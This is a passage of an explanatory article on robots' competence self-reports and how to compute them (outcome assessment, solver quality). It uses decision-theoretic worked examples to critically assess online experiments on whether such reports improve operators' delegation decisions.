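# Do robot competence reports improve operator reliance? The human-subject experiments

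## What a competence report is and how it is computed

A competence report is a robot's own prediction of how well it will do a given task. It is meant to help an operator who supervises an unmanned ground vehicle from a distance decide when the vehicle should drive itself. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a typical situation. The vehicle's sensors register the craters and debris around it, but the link to the operator's remote command centre has too little bandwidth to carry all of that information. The operator can leave the route to the vehicle's software, or switch to a high-bandwidth connection and steer by hand for part or all of the way. Losing the vehicle may end the mission, but an operator who never lets it drive itself takes on extra work and leaves its autonomy unused.

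A competence report can be as short as one sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some papers call it a proficiency, competency or self-confidence report. The sentence is based on a number called machine self-confidence, the robot's computed estimate of its ability to carry out its task.

### Trust, reliance and timing

Reliance is whether the operator lets the robot act. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The two often go together, but an operator may trust the automatic mode and still drive by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own driving also affect reliance. So higher trust ratings in an experiment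 don't show that operators relied on the robot differently, let alone better.

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts or relies on a robot and how well the robot performs. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997 about automation in general, named two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, or leaving automation in charge where it fails. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have succeeded. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

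A competence report could in principle reduce both disuse and misuse, but only if it increases operators' reliance in some cases and decreases it in others. A report that raised trust in every case would reduce disuse but make misuse worse. Too many warnings could also lead to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and repeated reports of low confidence before successful runs are a kind of false alarm.

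Reports also differ in when they arrive. Norton, Admoni and colleagues, in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, distinguish assessments made before the task (a priori), during it (in situ) and after it (post hoc). An a priori report reaches the operator while every option is still open, including not starting, but it can become outdated as conditions change and machines degrade. For in situ reports, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, built an algorithm that runs a fast statistical test of the robot's observations against its model's predictions. The algorithm uses the result to determine when to make a new assessment, instead of recomputing the estimate at every step.

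### From a hand-coded display to FaMSeC

The term "machine self-confidence" goes back to Hutchins and colleagues, who in 2015 proposed a display called the Trust Annunciator Panel. It alerted users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making during a task. Designers who knew the system coded the panel's confidence values by hand rather than calculating them.

That approach is limited because somebody must think of each situation in advance and assign it a value. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework from the University of Colorado Boulder, tries to remove the expert from this step. It derives the values from information that the robot's planner already produces when it sets up and solves a task (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*). The framework has five factors: alignment with what the user wants,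 validity of the robot's model of the world, quality of its planner ("solver quality"), favourability of the likely results ("outcome assessment") and past experience with similar tasks.

Experiments with human participants have concentrated on outcome assessment and solver quality. In some, online participants approved deliveries or switched between manual and automatic driving, and at least one experiment used a physical robot. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) works out computations for these two factors and describes the other three as harder to specify. Robots can also use a version of the model-validity factor, together with outcome assessment, to trigger a new report when conditions change during a task. The two main computations, however, take the other factors for granted. They make the large assumption that the robot has understood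 its user perfectly and that its model describes the task correctly.

### The planning problem underneath

Both factors are easiest to explain for a robot that plans with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting under uncertainty. It consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of landing in each next state after each action, and a reward, which is the number of points the robot gains or loses at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the robot got there.

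In the grid world of Conlon and colleagues, the state is the robot's square and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and hitting a crater subtracts 100 and ends the task. Debris makes the outcome of a move uncertain, because a robot that drives onto it ends up on a random open square next to it. The planner, or solver, uses this information to compute a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state so that the robot collects as many points as possible on average.

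Israelsen and colleagues give two main reasons for not simply reporting that average, which the planner has already computed. First, an average hides the spread of results, including the worst ones. Second, the points are largely arbitrary. A designer can double every reward without changing what the robot does, so the raw total means little to an operator. The operator needs the whole range of likely results, compared with a standard that comes from outside the planner.

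### Outcome assessment, step by step

The software first simulates the task many times under the robot's policy and records the total reward of each run. Conlon and colleagues used 100 runs for each map. Suppose 70 of them end at +80 because the robot reaches the goal after about twenty moves, and 30 end at −110 because it drives into a crater after about ten.

Next comes the threshold, the lowest total reward that the user would accept. In operation the user would choose it; Conlon and colleagues fixed it at 0 for their study. The software then measures how far each run lies above or below the threshold and averages each side over all the runs:

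- Upper part: 0.70 × 80 = 56
- Lower part: 0.30 × 110 = 33
- Ratio: 56 / 33 ≈ 1.7

Statisticians call the two parts the upper and lower partial moments. A ratio above 1 means the expected gains over the threshold exceed the expected shortfalls.

Since the ratio can be anything from zero to infinity, a third step maps it to a scale from −1 to +1. In the version of Israelsen and colleagues, with the curve's steepness at its simplest setting, the formula comes down to

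score = (upper − lower) / (upper + lower)

which here gives 23 / 89, or about 0.26. A robot whose every simulated run beats the threshold scores +1, one that always falls short scores −1, and a score of 0 means that gains and shortfalls balance.

The last step replaces the score with a phrase. The first two columns below follow Conlon and colleagues. The third, calculated only for this example, shows how many of the 100 runs would have to reach the goal for each phrase to apply.

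| Confidence phrase | Score | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| very bad | −1 to −0.75 | 0 to 16 |
| bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 17 to 45 |
| fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 46 to 69 |
| good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 70 to 90 |
| very good | 0.75 to 1 | 91 to 100 |

So the operator would read that the robot has "good confidence". The phrase is coarse, since it covers a robot that crashes in three runs out of ten as well as one that crashes in one out of ten. A single run can also change the label, because 69 successes instead of 70 would have been reported as "fair". With only 100 simulations, chance alone typically shifts the count by four or five, so a second batch on the same map could easily produce "fair" instead.

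The formula that Conlon and colleagues print leaves out the logarithm that Israelsen and colleagues apply to the ratio, and it seems to cover only half of its stated range. Rewards below zero make the lower part negative, so the ratio never rises above zero and the score stays between 0 and +1. A robot that crashed in every simulation would score 0 and report "fair" confidence. If the lower part is counted as a positive amount instead, the formula covers the other half of the range, and better robots get lower scores. The omission is probably a misprint, and the software probably used a different formula, because the paper lists "bad" and "very bad" among the phrases a robot could report. In the example, the printed formula gives 0.69, which is still "good".

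### What the score leaves out

The score depends on the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their probabilities, so a score of 0.26 is not a 26% chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a robot with equal chances of finishing 25 points above the threshold and 5 points below it. Its chance of success is 50%, but the ratio is 5 and the score is about 0.67. One limitation they point out is that very different prospects can have the same score. An even chance of +1 or −1 scores 0, and so does an even chance of +100 or −100. A moderately positive score may mean likely small gains together with a very unlikely large loss. An operator who must not lose the vehicle would want to know about that loss but could not learn of it from the phrase.

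One variant, the Omega ratio, ignores the margins and divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number below it, which gives the odds of landing above it. In the worked example the ratio is 70 / 30, or about 2.3, and the same mapping gives a score of 0.4. Unlike the score that uses margins, this one converts directly into a probability of success, here 70 percent.

Another variant, generalized outcome assessment, does not use rewards. The designer sorts the possible results into ranked classes, and the user picks the lowest acceptable class. The upper part of the score counts the probability of a result in that class once and the probability of a result one class better twice. The lower part counts the probability of each unacceptable result once for every class by which it falls short. For example, a delivery robot might have a 20 percent chance of getting lost, a 30 percent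 chance of arriving late and a 50 percent chance of arriving on time. If late arrival is acceptable, the upper part is 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3, the lower part is 0.2, and the score is 0.73. If only arrival on time is acceptable, the parts are 0.5 and 0.7, and the score is −0.17. The rating for the same robot on the same route falls from "good" to "fair" only because the user set a higher threshold. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies this variant to aircraft that fly beyond their supervisor's sight.

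### Solver quality

Outcome assessment takes the robot's plan as given, so a poor score can come from a poor plan rather than a hard task. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery truck that has to reach its destination before a gang of motorcyclists catches it. On a road network with several escape routes, a fully computed policy gave the truck good prospects. When the planner stopped before its policy had converged, every simulated run scored below zero and outcome assessment returned −1. That forecast was correct, but an operator who saw only the −1 would probably have blamed the road network instead of the unfinished policy.

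Solver quality distinguishes these cases. It compares the rewards the robot's planner achieves with those of a "trusted" planner, which uses more time and computing power than the robot has on board. Because the trusted planner is too slow to run before each task, a statistical model predicts its results. Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks for this purpose on 341 random road networks. The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the robot's planner does about as well as the trusted one.

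In the tests, a planner that searched nine steps ahead performed adequately on a network of 13 junctions, but planners of similar depth did badly on one with 45. Searching further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a planner that searched only one step ahead scored a respectable 0.83. Planners of middling depth probably did worse because they made the truck hesitate to avoid capture, which lost points for delay.

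A poor solver quality score gives the operator reason to doubt the outcome assessment, but a poor outcome assessment does not cast doubt on the solver quality score.

### Accurate reports from poor robots

A competence report can be accurate even when the robot is bad at the task. Norton and colleagues make this point by separating uncertainty from performance. A robot may predict with high confidence that a sequence of actions will fail, and if the sequence does fail, the report was a good one.

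Israelsen and colleagues point to the Brier score as a measure of this kind of accuracy. It is the average, across tasks, of the squared difference between the probability of success that the robot gave and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

If a robot succeeds at three of ten tasks and gives itself a 30 percent chance each time, its Brier score is 0.21. If it gives itself 90 percent each time, its score is 0.57, because its driving is just as poor but its reports are no longer accurate. A robot that succeeds at seven of ten tasks and gives itself 70 percent each time also scores 0.21, so an operator cannot use the Brier score to decide which of these two accurate robots to send. To approach a score of zero, a robot would have to predict which tasks it will fail, which is more useful than reporting its average success rate.

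The simulations behind a report come from the robot's own model of the task, so the report depends on the assumption about the other three factors. If the model leaves out mud, no simulated run will get stuck in it, and the report will overstate the robot's chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The model-validity factor is meant to catch such errors, but it is one of the three still unfinished. Testing the reports against more simulations helps only if those simulations include what the robot's model omits. Otherwise the reports can get an excellent Brier score in simulation and still mislead the operator when the ground is muddy.

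## When a report should change the decision to delegate

Whether an operator should let a robot attempt a task depends on the robot's chance of success and on what success, failure and cancellation are worth. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this kind of reasoning to choose between a person and a machine for detecting faults. They compared the expected value of each option, meaning its average result over many repetitions, based on the error rates of both, the prior probability of a fault and the values of right and wrong decisions. The same calculation gives a baseline for competence reports by showing how much a report is worth to an operator who uses it perfectly.

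### The delegation threshold

Suppose a success earns S points, a failure costs F and cancelling costs C. If the robot succeeds with probability p, approving the task earns pS − (1 − p)F on average, while cancelling always earns −C. Approving is the better choice when

p > (F − C) / (S + F)

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold, which depends only on the payoffs. Two operators with the same robot and the same report can therefore be right to make opposite decisions if their payoffs differ. The threshold rises with the penalty for failure and falls with the penalty for cancellation. Conlon and colleagues, for instance, deducted 5 points for a failure and 3 for a cancellation, which puts the threshold at 40% for an operator who never drives by hand.

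If the alternative is manual driving, the operator has to compare the robot's chance of success, p, with their own, h. If driving takes effort worth w points, delegating is better when p > h − w / (S + F). Delegating can therefore be the right choice even when the robot is less likely to succeed, because it saves the operator effort.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A success adds 1 point, a failure subtracts 2 and cancelling subtracts 0.25, so the threshold for approving a task is a success probability of (2 − 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The robot succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so approving an easy task gains 0.70 points on average and approving a hard one loses 1.10. The report labels each task as easy or hard, and the operator cannot tell which it is without the report.

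| What the operator does | Easy task | Hard task | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.70 | −1.10 | −0.20 |
| Cancels everything | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Follows a perfect report | 0.70 | −0.25 | +0.225 |
| Follows a report that is right 80% of the time | 0.51 | −0.42 | +0.045 |
| Follows a random report | 0.225 | −0.675 | −0.225 |

Without a report, the operator does best by approving every task. A perfect report improves on that by 0.425 points per task, and a report with 80% accuracy improves on it by 0.245. Following a random report is slightly worse than having none, because the operator needlessly cancels half of the easy tasks.

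The accuracy a report needs before it is worth following depends on how many points each mistake loses. Cancelling an easy task loses 0.95 points (−0.25 instead of 0.70), and cancelling a hard one saves 0.85. If the report is right with probability a, following it beats approving everything when 0.85a > 0.95(1 − a), or when a is above about 53%. This figure is low because the average task, with a 60% chance of success, is so close to the threshold that approving everything is barely better than cancelling everything. If a failure lost only 1 point, approving everything would be a much better policy, and a report would need to be more accurate to improve on it.

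Decision theorists call the possible gain from a report the value of information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* as the best average payoff with a signal minus the payoff of the best fixed action without it. The value is never negative, because a perfectly rational operator can ignore a useless signal. A random report therefore has a value of zero, although an operator who follows it loses 0.025 points per task. Experiments can show that a report does harm, because they measure what people do with it.

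### What makes a report useful

A report can help only if the robot's chance of success is above the threshold on some tasks and below it on others. Suppose the hard tasks in the example had a 65% chance of success instead of 30%. A perfect report would still identify them, but the operator should approve them anyway, so the report would not improve the decision. An experiment in which the robot nearly always succeeds is therefore unlikely to show a benefit, however good the reports are.

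The report also has to distinguish between tasks. A robot that always reported a 60% chance of success would be right on average, but the operator would have no basis for treating any task differently. Coarse wording can have a similar effect. In the earlier grid-world example, "fair" covers success rates from 46% to 69%, so an operator with a threshold of 58% could not tell from it whether to approve.

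A report is worth less when the operator can already tell easy tasks from hard ones. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call what a signal adds to a person's existing knowledge its marginal value. This can be far below its value to someone who knows nothing. Suppose the operator can judge from the map whether a task is easy or hard with 80% accuracy, and the report is also 80% accurate but makes its errors independently. Without the report, the operator would earn an average of 0.045 points per task. The report matters only when it disagrees with the operator's judgment, and then the task is equally likely to be easy or hard. The operator should approve the task in that case, because approving averages −0.20 points and cancelling gives −0.25. Over all tasks, this raises the average from 0.045 to 0.053. The report therefore adds 0.008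 points per task, compared with 0.245 for an operator who cannot read the map.

A null result is hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues point out that a signal adds little if it is uninformative or if the person's decisions already reflect the same information. An experiment that shows participants the whole map may therefore find no benefit from a report that would help an operator with a poor connection.

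Two sources can also be worth more together than separately, because together they can change a decision that neither could change alone. Suppose a warning sign identifies the type of task with 52% accuracy. When the sign indicates a hard task, the robot's chance of success is still 58.8%, so the operator should approve. If an independent report of the same accuracy also indicates a hard task, the chance falls to 57.6%, just below the threshold, and the operator should cancel.

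If the robot bases its report on the same warning sign, the report adds no information and the chance stays at 58.8%. But an operator who takes it for independent confirmation will put the chance at 57.6% and cancel. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. The loss here is tiny, but they show with a model that an informative signal can make decisions worse overall when the person counts shared evidence twice. They cite a study in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. Operators could make the same mistake with competence reports, because an operator who sees craters on a map may receive a report that the software computed from those same craters.

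Finally, the operator has to act on the report for the right tasks. The usual test of appropriate reliance is whether people accept a machine's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this test treats every error alike and confuses different sources of loss. It also judges a decision by a result nobody could have known in advance. In the example, approving an easy task is the right decision even though one in ten easy tasks fails. Approving a task with a 57% chance of success is technically a mistake, but it lowers the score by only 0.04 points on average.

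Guo and colleagues instead measure losses in points and divide them into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting the machine's advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. They developed the method for people choosing between their own judgement and an AI's recommendation, but it also fits the choice between approving and cancelling. Consider two operators who both receive a perfect report:

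- One approves every easy task but also half of the hard ones, and earns 0.0125 points per task. This operator loses half of the report's potential benefit of 0.425, all of it through relying on the robot too often.
- The other approves half of all tasks, which is the right proportion, but gets one in five of each kind wrong. The average is 0.045 points, and the loss is 42% of the potential benefit, all of it from failing to tell tasks apart.

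An experiment that recorded only how often people approved would find nothing wrong with the second operator.

### Better decisions without higher trust

A report can therefore improve decisions while average trust stays the same. An operator who trusts the robot moderately and has no other information might approve every other task, which earns an average of −0.225 points per task, the same as following a random report. With a perfect report, the operator still approves half the tasks, but now they are the easy ones, and the average rises to +0.225. Trust rises for the easy tasks and falls for the others, so a single trust rating at the end could fail to show any change.

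If reassuring messages instead persuaded the same operator to approve everything, trust ratings would probably rise, but the payoff would improve only from −0.225 to −0.20.

Lee and See describe two properties of trust that the average leaves out. Trust is well resolved when differences in a machine's capability produce matching differences in trust. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. A useful report should improve both. The natural way to check is to compare an operator's decisions after high and low reports, preferably alongside the robot's actual chance of success on each task.

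Some experimental evidence suggests that people can report more trust in a robot without delegating to it more often. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues asked 400 online participants whether to delegate missions to a simulated drone. They told half the participants that another person would control the drone, although software made the choices in every case. These participants reported higher trust but did not delegate significantly more often. Among those who knew they were dealing with a robot, overall trust alone predicted delegation less well than overall trust combined with judgements of the robot's capability and appetite for risk. The study did not test competence reports, and it may have missed a small effect on delegation.

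### The report as a difficulty rating

If an experiment finds that people make better decisions with reports, the obvious explanation is that they learned about the robot's competence. The main alternative is that they learned which tasks were difficult. A third party who had studied the map could have told them that, so the improvement would not depend on the robot's ability to assess itself.

This explanation is plausible because outcome assessment depends on the task as well as the vehicle. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a way of assessing "intrinsic task difficulty". The paper compares solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win. Similarly, outcome assessment would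 be lower if a vehicle had to collect an item far from the exit before leaving, even though the vehicle was no worse.

Conlon and colleagues observed more aborts when participants saw reports, and suggest that the reports may have indicated how difficult the task was. Their design makes this hard to rule out. Some of their robots followed the planned route only half the time and otherwise moved at random, but the reports, as the paper describes them, came from simulations of the planned policy without the random moves. A reliable robot and an erratic one would therefore have had the same informed report on the same map. Participants may have learned something about their chances from that report, but they could not have learned which kind of robot they had.

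An outcome assessment score can reflect the robot's competence as well as the task's difficulty if the simulations use the actual robot's plan and driving errors. For example, an unfinished plan lowered the score for Israelsen and colleagues' delivery truck. Even a score that reflects only difficulty could be valuable in the field, where the robot may be the only one close enough to see the craters.

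The distinction matters most when the operator can take over. Difficult ground may reduce the operator's chance of success as much as the robot's. Suppose the payoffs are as above, taking over loses the operator 0.3 points for effort, and moving from an easy map to a harder one lowers the robot's chance from 90% to 50% and the operator's from 95% to 55%. The robot is the better choice of driver on both maps, because the operator's small advantage is not worth the effort, but on the harder map cancelling is better than either. A difficulty rating would help the operator decide whether to cancel, but it would be a poor reason to take over. The operator would also need to know whether the ground is especially hard for the robot.

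### A control that would separate the explanations

Comparing computed reports with random or absent ones cannot show whether operators benefit from information about the robot or only from information about the task's difficulty. Seeing any message might make people more careful, and a random report controls for that effect. But a random report contains neither kind of information, so a computed report could lead to better delegation decisions because of either one.

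The missing control is a difficulty rating from a third party, in the same format and with the same range of phrases as the robot's report, but based only on the map. The experiment also needs robots of different ability on each map. Otherwise, the rating and the report could carry the same information, and comparing them would test only whether people respond differently when the message comes from a robot.

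The cleanest version would use two robots with opposite strengths. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time on ground with debris and 30% of the time in narrow passages, and the other does the reverse. If each robot appears equally often on each kind of map, both kinds have an average success rate of 60%. With the invented payoffs, participants who had only the map rating could earn at most −0.20 points per task, by approving everything, while those who followed accurate reports from the robots could earn +0.225. If the second group clearly scored higher, that would be evidence that people can use information about the robot itself, since map difficulty could not explain the difference. The two robots would have to look identical and switch unpredictably between tasks, or participants might learn from experience which one they had and no longer need the report.

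## An online experiment on approving or cancelling robot deliveries

In one early experiment, participants decided only whether a robot should set off, and could not drive it manually. Brett Israelsen ran the experiment for a 2019 doctoral dissertation at the University of Colorado Boulder, with 255 paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each map showed a delivery truck that had to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang caught it, and participants approved or cancelled the run. Some saw competence reports from the truck, while others saw only the map.

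Israelsen and Ahmed wrote in a 2022 summary that the reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker positive effect on the trust they reported and a negligible effect on how long they took to decide. In a longer 2025 article, the research team this time attributed the improvement to participants who saw two reports at once. Neither summary gives average scores, test statistics or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell from them how large the "strong" effect was.

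The dissertation is the main source for the experiment. The team has also cited a conference chapter for it, *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019), which presents their method for computing solver quality. The chapter's 2018 preprint describes simulations of the planner but no human participants.

### The task and the pay

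Each participant judged 40 runs, for 10,200 decisions in all. The maps were random and varied in the destination and the starting points of the truck and the gang. The truck planned its route by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves before choosing the next one. Participants could not steer the truck or change its plan.

Participants earned money for each approved run that ended in a delivery. They lost a lot if the gang captured a truck they had approved, and a little if they cancelled. The summaries do not give the amounts. A large capture penalty raises the delegation threshold and a small cancellation penalty lowers it only a little, so participants should have approved only runs with fairly good prospects. With the invented payoffs used earlier (1 point for a success, a loss of 2 for a failure and of 0.25 for a cancellation), the threshold was 58%.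 With a loss of 5 points for a capture instead of 2, it would be 79%.

The truck's planner had its own rewards, which may not have matched the participants' pay. For a similar vehicle, Israelsen and colleagues suggested +1,000 for reaching the exit, −1,000 for capture and −1 for each step. If the truck used those values and any total above zero counted as acceptable, its outcome assessment would turn positive at a success rate of about 50%. At a 70% success rate, the assessment would be about 0.39, which is "good" on Conlon and colleagues' later scale. But a participant who lost 5 points for each capture should still cancel that run, because approving it would lose 0.80 points on average, while cancelling would lose only 0.25.

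Participants in that position would have to work out for themselves how good a report must be to justify approval. They could probably learn this from experience since, according to the 2025 article, they observed the truck's performance. Some early mistakes may therefore have come from inexperience with the reports rather than flaws in them.

### The four groups

Each person stayed in one of four groups throughout (a between-subjects design). One group saw no report, one saw outcome assessment, one saw solver quality and one saw both. The same kind of planner drove the truck in every group. The software converted each numerical score into a point on a Likert scale, an ordered scale used in questionnaires. Neither summary reproduces the scale's wording.

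The summaries also omit the group sizes, but an even split of the 255 participants into four groups would put about 64 in each. A standard comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment was therefore large enough to find a strong effect of having reports, but it could easily have missed a small advantage of two reports over one.

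Because each participant was in only one group, nobody could learn about the truck from its reports and then use that knowledge in runs without reports. Using separate groups also made the comparison noisier, because some people are more cautious than others and some got easier maps by chance. If half of all maps were easy, one participant could well have received 24 easy ones and another 16. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but they make small effects harder to detect.

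### One report or two

The two summaries differ on what each report did alone. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, either report or both had a strong positive effect on the score. In the 2025 version, the group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups. Both statements could be true, for example if the average scores were 0 without reports, 10 with either one and 15 with both.

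The 2025 wording would also fit a result in which the second report added nothing. Suppose the three groups with reports each averaged 10 and the group without averaged 0. The group with both reports would then beat the other three groups combined by 10 to 6.7, even though it did no better than either group with one report. To find out whether two reports are better than one, the researchers would have to compare the group with both reports directly with the better of the two single-report groups.

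There is reason to expect little from the second report in this task. A bad plan already lowers the outcome assessment, and a participant who can only approve or cancel has no use for knowing that the plan is to blame. Three idealised cases show how the two reports compare:

| Road network | Plan | Outcome assessment | Solver quality | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several escape routes | Good | High | High | Approve |
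| Several escape routes | Poor | Low | Low | Cancel |
| No safe route | Good | Low | High | Cancel |

Following outcome assessment alone leads to the right decision in all three cases, while following solver quality alone leads to the wrong one in the last case, where an excellent planner has an almost hopeless task. If the three cases were equally common, the truck succeeded 90% of the time in the first and 30% in the others, and a capture lost 2 points, someone who followed outcome assessment would average +0.07 points per run, compared with −0.22 for someone who followed solver quality.

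Even so, a report of solver quality alone could have raised scores in the experiment. In the same example, a participant who had no information and approved every other run would average −0.38. Following the report would improve on this because the participant would approve all the good runs instead of half of them. The participant would also cancel more runs where the plan is poor and approve more where no route is safe, but these two effects would offset each other. Still, cancelling everything would average −0.25, nearly as good as following the report.

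If the two ratings together really did work better than outcome assessment alone, the most likely reason is that outcome assessment was imprecise. It relies on a limited number of simulations, and converting the results to a few categories discards detail. Solver quality comes from a different calculation and might have helped with borderline cases. Participants may also have been more willing to act when the two ratings agreed, whether or not the second added any information.

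### Score and completed deliveries

The summaries also use different measures of success. Israelsen and Ahmed refer to the total score, while the 2025 article describes better performance as completing more deliveries on average. The difference matters because the easiest way to complete more deliveries is to approve every one.

The table below shows 40 runs, 20 easy ones with a 90% success rate and 20 hard ones with a 30% success rate. A delivery earns 1 point and a cancellation loses 0.25, as before. The last two columns give the total score under a moderate and a heavy capture penalty.

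| What the participant does | Delivered | Captured | Cancelled | Score if a capture costs 2 | Score if a capture costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every other run | 12 | 8 | 20 | −9 | −33 |
| Approves every run | 24 | 16 | 0 | −8 | −56 |
| Cancels every run | 0 | 0 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| Approves only the easy runs | 18 | 2 | 20 | +9 | +3 |

A participant who approves every run completes more deliveries than one who chooses perfectly, so the number of deliveries does not measure good judgement. The score is also a flawed measure when the penalty for a capture is high. With a penalty of 5 points, a participant who switched from approving every other run to cancelling them all would gain 23 points, nearly two-thirds of the gain from switching to perfect selection. A message that merely made people nervous could therefore improve scores substantially.

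The number of deliveries and the score are more informative together than separately. Cancelling more runs indiscriminately reduces deliveries, and approving more runs indiscriminately reduces the score if the average run is not worth approving. In that case, a group that improved on both measures must have chosen better runs. The 2025 article describes the delivery task as difficult and the capture penalty as heavy, so the average run probably was not worth approving. If the group with both reports did complete more deliveries and score higher, its members were probably distinguishing good runs from bad ones. This inference does not extend to the groups with one report, because the summaries mention no increase in deliveries for them.

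The effect on decision time suggests the same conclusion. Participants would probably have taken longer if the reports had helped mainly by making them study the map more closely. The reports could still have made them more cautious without slowing them down, and the experiment didn't include random reports to test for that.

All groups saw the map, which makes a strong effect more impressive. But it is hard to judge by eye whether a truck can outmanoeuvre a moving pursuer, so the reports may have had much to add.

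### Whether the rise in trust shows calibration

In the 2025 article, the researchers interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign. The truck's task was difficult and participants had seen how it performed, so a modest increase suggested to them that people had reasonable expectations of the truck. They imply that trust would have risen more if participants had been reacting only to the presence of reports.

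The size of the increase does not show whether trust was calibrated, because a superficial reaction can also be small. Judging calibration requires comparing each group's trust with the truck's actual success rate, rather than comparing the two groups' average ratings with each other.

Another possible cause is that participants with reports saw the truck succeed more often. A cancelled run normally has no visible result, so people learn about the truck only from the runs they approve. In the table above, someone who approves every other run sees the truck succeed in 12 of 20 attempts (60%), while someone who approves only the easy runs sees it succeed in 18 of 20 (90%). The second person has good reason to rate the same truck more highly.

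In that case the reports would have raised trust indirectly, by improving the choice of runs. The higher trust would have some basis but wouldn't be well calibrated, since the second person might greatly overestimate how the truck would do on a random map. The researchers could have checked this by simulating the cancelled runs and showing everyone the results. All groups would then have seen the truck's full record, and any remaining difference in trust would need another explanation. People who earned more may also have rated the truck more favourably because the experiment had gone well for them.

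The scores give some support to the team's interpretation. The reports had a strong effect on the score and a weaker one on trust, which suggests that they did not work mainly by making people like the truck. But this evidence concerns which runs people approved, and the trust survey, which participants answered only after the runs, adds little to it.

### Easy and hard maps

Neither summary separates the results for easy and hard maps, so the total score doesn't show whether the reports led people to approve fewer hard runs, which would reduce misuse, or more easy ones, which would reduce disuse.

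A heavy capture penalty makes the score mostly a measure of misuse. If a report leads the participant who approves every other run to cancel all the hard runs, with no change on the easy ones, the score rises by 29.5 points under a capture penalty of 5 points. If the report instead leads this person to approve all the easy runs, with no change on the hard ones, the score rises by only 6.5. With a penalty of 2 points, the two improvements would raise the score by similar amounts, 8.5 and 9.5 points. The strong effect that Israelsen and Ahmed describe could therefore have come almost entirely from avoided captures, even if participants still cancelled many runs that the truck would have completed.

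Researchers should be able to analyse the experiment's data more closely by simulating the truck many times on each map to estimate its chance of success, then plotting each group's approval rate against that chance. If the reports helped people choose which runs to approve, the approval rate would rise more steeply with the chance of success in the groups that saw them. If the reports only made people more cautious, the rate in those groups would be lower by a similar amount at every chance of success. The analysis would have to account for each person making 40 decisions, because otherwise the decisions of a few very cautious people could be counted as hundreds of independent observations.

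### What approving and cancelling leave out

Participants never drove the robot, so their driving skill and the effort of driving could not affect the results, and no one could have cancelled a run because they preferred manual control. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of whether reports help people choose which tasks to delegate.

It also removed most of what a supervisor could do with a report. Israelsen and colleagues originally imagined a vehicle leading a convoy away from a pursuer, with a supervisor who could question its actions during the trip and tell it to head aggressively for the exit or be more cautious. That supervisor could respond to a poor solver quality score by giving the planner more time or changing its instructions. In the experiment, the only possible response was to cancel, so the results probably understate what solver quality could contribute.

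The restriction also meant that participants didn't need to know whether a low score came from the truck or the road network, since they had to cancel either way. An operator who can take the wheel would need to know the cause. That operator could also wait to see how the run develops before stepping in, whereas Israelsen's participants had to decide before the truck moved.

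## An online experiment on switching between manual and autonomous driving

In a later online experiment, Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people on Mechanical Turk to supervise a simulated robot driving to a goal. Participants could let the robot drive itself, take over the steering at any moment, or abort the task. Before some tasks, they saw a report of the robot's competence. When the reports were computed from the robot's simulations, fewer tasks ended in a crater and participants aborted more tasks. Participants also steered more when the report stated low confidence, apparently even when the confidence phrase had been chosen at random. Their trust ratings hardly changed.

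Several of the printed statistics are wrong or overstate the evidence, but the main result survives correction.

### The game

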